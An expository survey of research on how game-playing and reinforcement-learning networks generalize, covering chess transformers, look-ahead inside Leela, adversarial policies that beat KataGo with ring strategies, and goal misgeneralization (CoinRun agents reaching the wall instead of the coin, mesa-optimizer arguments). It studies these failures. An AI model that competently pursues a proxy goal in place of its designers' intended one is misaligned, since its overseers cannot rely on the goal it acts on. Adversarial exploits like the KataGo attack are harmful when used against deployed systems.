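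The ChessBench dataset draws on 10 million games played on Lichess, a free chess site. For each legal move in each position, the chess engine Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the player's chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The largest model trained on it has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It receives a position and a possible move, and predicts which of 128 equal ranges contains Stockfish's estimate. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

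The model reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions occurred in the training data, so memorization cannot explain the result. Stockfish solved 99.8% at the speed used to produce the labels. In a tournament between programs, the model was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. With a gap that size, the weaker player scores about 9% of the points.

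The model's Lichess rating was only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why its rating against people was so much higher. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on. Programs may also punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

Some of the model's weaknesses came from its labels and inputs. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves required, but Ruoss and colleagues labeled every such case as a 100% chance of winning. Checkmates in three and five moves therefore had the same label, and the model sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew the game. It also received no record of earlier moves, so it could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. More computation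 would not have supplied the missing information. When the model's top five moves all looked certain to win, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them, which contributed slightly to the model's rating of 2895.

They also compared smaller models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The model with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, the one with 8 solved 79.5%, and the one with 16 solved 81.3%. The model with 32 layers did no better than the one with 16. The model with 4 layers was an exception to the trend and did worst of all.

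*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network similar in size to ChessBench's largest model. It solved as many puzzles and had a slightly higher rating, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move, because it needs one evaluation per position instead of one per legal move. It can also learn how each pair of squares is related, which suits chess, where bishops move along diagonals. The comparison does not isolate the effect of these changes, because the network also learned from different data, 500 million games that an earlier program had played against itself.

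A network without search can be right where Stockfish is wrong. In one game, the weaker side had built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side could not break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as clearly won. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a 76% probability of a draw, and the game ended in a draw. A training label from Stockfish would have been wrong for this position.

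### Boards that the training data left out

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used ChessBench to test a model on kinds of position it had never seen. They removed every board on which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These boards, which can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, made up about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions.

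Mészáros and colleagues then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's preferred move. The model could choose illegal moves. They tested it on the kinds of board they had removed, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards where White had 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone black king.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top ten |
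|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with unusual piece sets | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
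| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The model's ability to choose legal moves carried over well to unfamiliar positions. Nearly all of its 1,968 possible outputs were illegal in any given position, yet it chose a legal move at least 96% of the time in every test except the one with boards crowded with knights and rooks. Its only illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles were four that moved a *pinned* piece, meaning a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. It avoided this mistake in the other 338 puzzles that contained a pinned piece.

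The quality of the model's moves is harder to judge, but agreement with Stockfish is a fair test on puzzles because each has one move that is clearly better than the rest. Unusual pieces made little difference to the results. The model found the complete solution to 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones.

In other positions, several moves may be equally good, but Stockfish still has to rank them. Mészáros and colleagues scored the model with a newer version of Stockfish than the one that had labelled the data, and the two versions agreed on only 63 of 100 ordinary boards. The model agreed with the newer version on 57 of the same boards. Its 56.3% on ordinary positions is therefore close to the rate at which the two versions agree.

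A top-ten score has the same problem in the shuffled starting positions. A player has at most 20 legal first moves, and Mészáros and colleagues point out that only about 12 are common choices, because players rarely move a pawn one square. A random pick from those 12 would be among Stockfish's top ten about 83% of the time, so the model's scores of 84.6% and 88.8% are not impressive. Its 23% agreement with Stockfish's first choice is more informative, since random picks would agree about 8% of the time.

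On boards with too many pieces of one type, the drop in agreement from 56.3% to 30.5% may be partly because the positions are lopsided. The player had at most two legal moves on 181 of the 1,000 boards, compared with 35 of 1,000 ordinary boards. A player whose king is nearly trapped may lose whatever they play, while a player with three queens may have dozens of winning moves. Mészáros and colleagues argue that positions late in a game have fewer good moves, which should make agreement easier. Measuring how much each of the model's moves reduced its chance of winning would help settle the question.

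The model did worst on boards with many knights and rooks, where it matched Stockfish's top choices no more often than random legal moves would. By a rough count, White has about 70 legal moves on such a board, so a random one would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.4% of the time and one of its top ten about 14% of the time. Many of the model's moves may still have been winning, given White's huge advantage.

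Complete games avoid the problem of equally good moves. Against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the model scored 61% of the points in ordinary chess but only 36% in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Its opening moves may partly explain the gap. In 72% of the Chess960 starting positions, it advanced the c-pawn or the d-pawn two squares, which Stockfish did in only 28%. These are popular first moves in ordinary chess, where the same pieces always stand behind those pawns. The model's Lichess rating was nevertheless about the same in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also rely on familiar openings, but the model faced quite different opponents in the two games.

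The model did worst in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It made legal moves 96% of the time but scored only 15% of the points. It won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too, which may be why the model did better as Black.

### Outplaying the players in the records

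All the moves this model learned to copy came from Stockfish. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained on human games, which contain many players' mistakes, can play better than the best of those players. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games between players below a set rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, provided that they nearly always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability.

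Log loss rewards a model for matching the players' average move frequencies, but that alone would not have been enough. If every player is equally represented in every position, a model that plays with these frequencies gets the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best player's.

Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, changes this. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide evenly among six worse ones. The model then plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5, and 98% at 0.25. Lowering the temperature is in effect like taking a vote among the players, which the best move wins because their mistakes are spread across several moves.

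Players with different strengths can also make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose one player plays perfectly in endgames and at random elsewhere, and another does the opposite. In an endgame with 20 legal moves and one best move, the average of their move probabilities is 52.5% for the best move and 2.5% for each of the others. The move with the highest average probability is correct in every position, although each player is often wrong.

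Zhang and colleagues found that a low temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The low temperature probably helped most where a weak player was likely to make a serious mistake.

Voting lowers accuracy if most people make the same mistake. The dispatcher in the earlier example sends the van to the bakery first 70% of the time, although the shortest route starts at the hospital. A model that matched her frequencies would be right 30% of the time, but almost never at a low temperature.

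Voting also doesn't help much when the players tend to make the same moves. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Players' moves were less varied in the dataset with the higher rating limit, but the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames.

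The theory assumes that the model is tested on the same kinds of position it trained on, so its conclusions may not hold for unfamiliar ones. Even in ordinary games, most positions after about the fifteenth move are unique, so the model has no recorded votes to count and has to generalize from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions no expert could devise. Mészáros and colleagues cite later work by Abreu and colleagues (2025) on the possibility that a model combines different players' strengths into new strategies.

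### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without an external search may only recognize patterns, or it may work out future moves within its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Leela normally combines a network with a search, but they studied the network alone. The network has 15 layers and processes each square of the board as a separate token.

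Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each solution included the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They then used activation patching, as in the study of Llama3-8B's arithmetic, to copy the activity for one square from a slightly altered board into a run on the original board.

The square where the player's *next* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would lower it only to 37%. A single number, among about 1.5 million, controlled how much information passed from the next move's square to the first move's. In a tenth of the puzzles, setting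 that number to zero reduced the odds enough to lower a probability of 50% to below 18%. A simple classifier could also identify the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the network represents particular future moves and uses them to choose the current one. It does not show that the network looks ahead in every position, because Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were likely to require it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and considers several lines of play. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

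The network can also find the right move and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and still found look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

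In 87% of these puzzles, the solution involved giving up a piece, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This probably helps in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the version that stopped one layer early was rated about 600 points lower than the full network.

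The training target does not explain the errors. Leela's network learns to predict how often its search examines each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of the weight on average. The positions had most likely never come up in training, but if they had, the labels would have favoured the correct move.

To test whether the preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activity shortly before the final layers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had got wrong before and failed 129 that it had got right. However, the changed network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from making the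 network more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because many of them require a sacrifice.

The network can calculate ahead, but it also has a tendency to choose safe moves, and in rare positions this tendency can override a correct calculation. With enough search, the complete Leela program still finds the right move.

### The ring of stones that Go programs misjudge

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a network with a search and plays far better than any person, but even an enormous amount of search has not corrected one of the network's errors. The search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

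In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that prevented this and retrained the attacker, which found a different weakness.

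*Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, describes the new strategy. The attacker builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but does not take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

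The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Searching ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With so few games, the true rate at that setting could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

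The attacker loses to amateur Go players. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the strategy against several other strong Go programs.

This attacker chose positions to exploit KataGo's errors, whereas Mészáros and colleagues chose their chess boards without regard to their model's weaknesses. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes attacks on models that play board games, including one in which the opponent always picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply illegally. A model that moves legally on 97% of unfamiliar boards might do much worse against such an opponent.

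Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo must have some weak spots, because optimal play is intractable. Intractability does not explain this weakness, though, since amateurs can learn to see the danger and counting the empty points next to a group takes very little computation. KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network had learned to judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large groups. For example, the network might pass counts of empty points from each stone to its neighbours and add them up. This may give the right total for a line of stones, but in a ring it can count the same points twice.

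Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three fixes for the problem. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, which was to start a small share of its practice games from positions that contained rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained another version of KataGo through nine rounds, alternately improving an attacker and teaching KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. They then trained new attackers against each version. The table gives their results, plus one from *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research.

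| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, network of December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice with rings, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some form of ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that some of the newer attacks delay the collapse beyond what the network can predict. That explanation fits the two-stone attack better than the ring attack that still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

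The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After practising with rings, it almost never lost to the original attacker, and new attackers needed more training. But each defence worked mainly against strategies KataGo had already faced. The new rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but these differences mattered little to a person defending against them. KataGo had apparently learned to recognize particular kinds of ring without learning a rule that applies to all of them.

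The transformer's failure shows that the weakness does not depend on convolution. Too few layers are also an unlikely explanation, because the transformer had 16, and in Ye and colleagues' analysis of graph connectivity, even 6 layers could follow a chain of 729 links, more than the number of points on a Go board. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper network would solve the problem, but they suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that always plays itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgment, so neither side tries to capture the ring and training does not correct the error.

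If that is right, KataGo needs more varied opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest training it against a population of different programs, or finding attacks with less computation so that it can train against many more of them. In their nine rounds of training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

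## Proxy goals that are pursued competently in new settings

KataGo loses its rings of stones because it misjudges how safe they are, but it is still playing to win. A system can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. For example, a program trained to fetch a coin might clear the obstacles in an unfamiliar level but run past the coin and stop at the far wall. Reaching the wall is a *proxy goal*, an objective that differs from the intended one but that the system pursues competently because the two coincided in training.

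### Telling a proxy goal from a plain error

A system shows goal misgeneralization when, in a new setting, it remains capable, scores badly on the intended goal, and scores well on a proxy goal that someone can name. A program that runs into the first monster reaches neither the coin nor the wall, so its failure is a plain error rather than goal misgeneralization. Calling the wall a goal is a claim only about behaviour. It means that the program will find its way there even in levels it has never seen.

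Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the test into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions that a system produces. Either an agent was pursuing some reward function $R$, or a "device" was following some fixed rule $d$ without any goal. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is an average over the possibilities, weighted by priors $\eta$:

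$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs if a policy gets low reward in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the policy's behaviour under a model of agents that pursue goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability under a model of devices that map inputs to outputs without pursuing a goal. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goals best fit the behaviour.

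Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using routes they had constructed. A route that led straight to where the goal used to be had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a route that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorized path. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose. For the agents they trained, they therefore proposed a likely proxy and watched whether the behaviour matched it. This does not rule out other proxies that would produce the same behaviour.

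### The coin, the cheese and the keys

These experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

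The agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to find out which. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right. The network also had a second part, the critic, which predicts future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its predictions in 950 images. The two parts had thus learned different proxies from the same reward.

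The coin had some influence on the agent's behavior. Even when every training level had the coin at the end, the agent missed the moved coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in mazes where a mouse had to reach cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

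In another maze task, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent couldn't find it by learning a location. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. In 102 trials, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer intended, since the training mazes gave no reason to prefer shape over colour.

In the last environment, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest it opened used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to pick up the keys displayed in its inventory.

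This proxy differs from the others because keys were a means to the reward. Collecting too many is a milder failure than missing the coin. Training discounted rewards by 0.1% per step, so a 100-step detour before opening a chest reduces the chest's value by about 10%, while never opening it forfeits the full value.

### Whether the intended goal was too hard

None of these agents needed a proxy to save computation. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed CoinRun to be tractable for the learning methods of the time (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018), and with enough training their agents learned to play nearly optimally on all levels. The coin is visible on the screen, and reaching it takes much the same skills as reaching the wall.

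Changing the training data was enough to change the goal that agents pursued, without giving the network more computation for choosing an action. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents with the same architecture became much better at going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in a level.

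The cause was therefore underspecification, as with the pictures of stars and moons. Information about the new levels might help even without rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent went for the coin after it continued learning on the changed levels without reward information.

Training can also fail to distinguish two goals even when the data show which one is rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward comes when the lamp lights up, so its timing shows that the reward is for lighting the lamp. But training selects agents by their behavior, and an agent whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is to light the lamp. Their behavior would differ only if the button stopped working or there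 was another way to turn on the lamp.

### Choosing training levels by regret

The 2% result suggests adding a few *distinguishing levels*, in which the proxy and the intended goal conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how many are enough, and whether training can find rare ones without anyone knowing what the proxy is.

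Suppose that reaching the cheese earns one point and that the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. If every level is solvable, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99 points. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average may therefore produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal make up at most a share $\epsilon$ of the training levels, some policy within $\epsilon$ of the best average pursues the proxy perfectly. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether training leads to it depends on inductive bias.

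Their alternative scores a policy $\pi$ by its *regret* on each level $\theta$, which is how far its expected reward $V$ falls short of the best achievable there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere.

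An agent that always sees the whole level could in principle act optimally on each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within $\epsilon$ of zero, the agent's regret is at most $\epsilon$ on any level. Its average regret is therefore at most $\epsilon$ on any mix of levels, however much that mix differs from the training mix. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

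In practice, the adversary stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. One method, PLR, can store only levels it has drawn from the training mix. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, so a single rare level can turn into many. In the main experiments, these alterations could move walls or the mouse, but not the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods in three mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner; in another, it was usually on a dish; and the third had keys and chests. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the intended goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The best version of ACCEL succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tried, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

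Longer ordinary training helped only a little. In the dish maze, it gradually overcame the proxy when one level in 1,000 distinguished the proxy from the true goal. When such levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the regret methods did in 200 million.

ACCEL's best results relied on knowing the best possible score for every level. For the key maze, a program calculated that score by comparing 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect the keys and open the chests. A more realistic version instead used the highest score any agent had reached on that level during training. In the key maze, this version did worse than ordinary training. Agents were unlikely to reach high scores by chance on levels with few chests, so the highest recorded score stayed low and the estimated regret was small even though the true regret was large.

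The same problem would arise on tasks whose ideal function is intractable, such as delivery routing. A company that measured regret against the best known route would underestimate regret on lists of stops for which every available method found a poor route.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that choosing the levels with the lowest scores fails completely, although it avoids the need to know the best possible score. The adversary picked mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In most runs of the corner maze, such mazes made up about 80% of the stored levels, compared with 18% of levels drawn at random with the cheese in the corner. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has zero regret.

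The regret methods also failed when the training mix contained no distinguishing levels and altering the existing levels could not create any. ACCEL succeeded without such levels in the mix if its alterations could move the cheese. The reward must also be correct on the rare levels, since the adversary will make them common in training.

### Predicting which goal an agent will acquire

When the training data fit several goals, which one is learned depends on the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how conspicuous the dish was while keeping the mazes and the reward the same. The network's input normally contained one map showing the cheese and six identical maps showing the dish. With only one dish map, even ordinary training was fairly robust when levels that distinguished the goals were rare. Adding more copies of the dish map made the mouse much more likely to go for the dish. This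 matches the earlier calculation, in which a cue three times as large dominated the model's output.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goal from its whole training history. Their agents learned to find one kind of object in a small maze, such as a red cross. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, which gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal. They tested the resulting 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, using 100 mazes per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that had never been a goal.

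Most of these pairs have no right answer, because training on red crosses does not determine whether an agent should prefer a red ring or a blue cross. The study is therefore about which goals emerge rather than errors.

The agents were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 90% of the time, excluding near ties.

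Some features influenced the agents more than others, which helps explain these preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least. But this ranking depends on the objects. An agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds, and Langosco and colleagues' maze agent also favoured colour over shape.

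Agents often kept their preferences from the first training stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still went for blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned the new feature less strongly.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a simple model. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. If $v$ lists the values and $\phi$ marks the features of the current goal, complete training changes the values to

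$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot v}{\phi\cdot K\phi}\,K\phi.$$

Here $1/\tau$ is the value at which a goal stops producing further learning, about 1.43 in the fitted model. The table $K$ records how strongly training on one feature changes the value of another. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, and all values starting at zero for simplicity, the model predicts:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
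|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the agent already values red when it first meets a red cross. Its estimate of the cross's value therefore starts closer to the target, so it has less to learn about the cross's shape. This agent would slightly prefer a diamond to a cross of the same colour, even though its most recent goal was a cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

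To test the model, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with irrelevant objects in the maze, for a total of 298 agents. They fitted one set of 57 parameters to all of them and measured the average prediction error as a KL divergence. On training histories left out of the fit, the full model's error was 0.153, compared with 0.207 for a version that considered only the last goal and 0.368 for assuming that every outcome is equally likely. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.155, so order explains little of the overall variation, though it matters a great deal in some cases.

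Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, but it also predicted the behavior of agents with two. Its error rose to 0.185, still about half the error from assuming equal odds. This is encouraging for predicting proxy goals before deployment, but the evidence comes from one type of network in simple mazes, with a single training run for each training history. The model adds up the values of separate features, which may not work for goals that lack this additive structure.

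### When the intended goal costs too much to compute

Hubinger and colleagues give a different reason to expect proxies, which applies to a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. This objective may differ from the one the designers used in training. If the designers' objective takes a lot of computation to evaluate, a model with a simpler-to-compute proxy can use the saved computation to make better plans.

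Suppose the delivery company rewards a planning agent for how many customers it keeps over the next year. The agent has 1,000 units of computation each morning. Predicting a plan's effect on customer loyalty takes 100 units, while counting the parcels it would deliver on time takes one. The agent can compare 10 plans by loyalty or 1,000 by parcels. If the plans' effects on loyalty are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical plan. If parcel counts are also normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with loyalty, the plan with the highest count among 1,000 is on average $0.8\times3.24=2.59$ standard deviations better for loyalty than a typical plan.

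The agent that counts parcels earns more of the intended reward, and would with any correlation above about 0.47. More data from the same mornings would not remove this proxy, because it earns more even when the records include every morning on which parcels and loyalty diverge. In CoinRun, a small share of such cases was enough to remove the proxy. Suppose the company expands to a town where thieves take parcels from doorsteps, and the correlation falls to zero. Choosing among 1,000 plans by parcel count would then not increase loyalty, while an agent that evaluated loyalty directly would still gain 1.54 standard deviations.

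More computation helps only slowly in this example. With 1,000 times as much, the two agents would do about equally well on ordinary mornings. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that more capacity makes a faithful internal objective easier to represent, but may also make a model more likely to search by an internal objective at all.

They add two related arguments. First, the intended objective may depend on facts that the agent cannot observe, and training would then have to build a model of those facts into the agent. A proxy that refers directly to the agent's inputs has a shorter description, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Second, the agent may learn the proxy earlier. It has to know how its actions affect parcels before it can benefit from knowing how parcels affect loyalty, so gradual training may make it good at pursuing the proxy before it learns the link to loyalty.

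All this is theoretical, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues on the related point that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when their designers train them on a proxy.

### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favours organisms that leave many descendants, yet people mostly pursue food, sex, company and comfort. In Hubinger and colleagues' account, these are proxies that evolution computed in advance. A child who cared only about passing on her genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce her chance of having children twenty years later. Early humans could not have known what a gene was. The proxies worked well enough in ancestral environments, but people now eat more sugar than is good for them and use contraception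 to have sex without conceiving.

The analogy with evolution is imperfect. Evolution produced genes that build a brain with certain rewards, and each brain then learns from its own surroundings, so a person in a modern city was never trained on the savanna. Someone who learns to like ice cream has been rewarded for eating it, so this learning has worked as usual. The mismatch is between the brain's rewards and reproduction, which makes the case closer to a designer choosing a poor reward than to CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the agent still learned a different goal.

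Evolution had fewer ways to shape behaviour than engineers have. It could not reward an organism for its eventual number of descendants, because that number is known too late, and it could not correct a person's behaviour halfway through life. Engineers can often reward the outcome they want, watch what the system learns and change the training. Evolution acts on the brain only through a small genome, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, while machine learning adjusts a network's weights directly.

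Any process that selects by results can favour a proxy if the proxy and the goal coincide, which is one reason to think these differences don't matter much. But this repeats the argument from ambiguous data, and CoinRun provides better evidence for that argument.

The analogy with evolution supports the claim that proxy goals can arise when an objective is hard to evaluate. It cannot show that computational difficulty alone is enough to produce them, because evolution also involved delayed feedback, hidden facts and a small genome. It also doesn't indicate how often gradient descent would produce them. The analogy fits best where engineers cannot measure the outcome they want and instead reward a substitute, such as human ratings.

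### Separating cost from ambiguity

To test the argument that agents learn proxies because the intended goal takes too much computation, an experiment would have to vary how much computation that goal takes, relative to what the agent can do, while keeping the training data fixed. None of the experiments described here does this. Langosco and colleagues changed where the coin appeared, Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how often the proxy failed and how conspicuous it was, and Brown and Young changed the goals and their order. Ye and colleagues' work on graph connectivity comes closer, since it compares distances in a graph with what a network's layers can handle, but it studies answers rather than goals.

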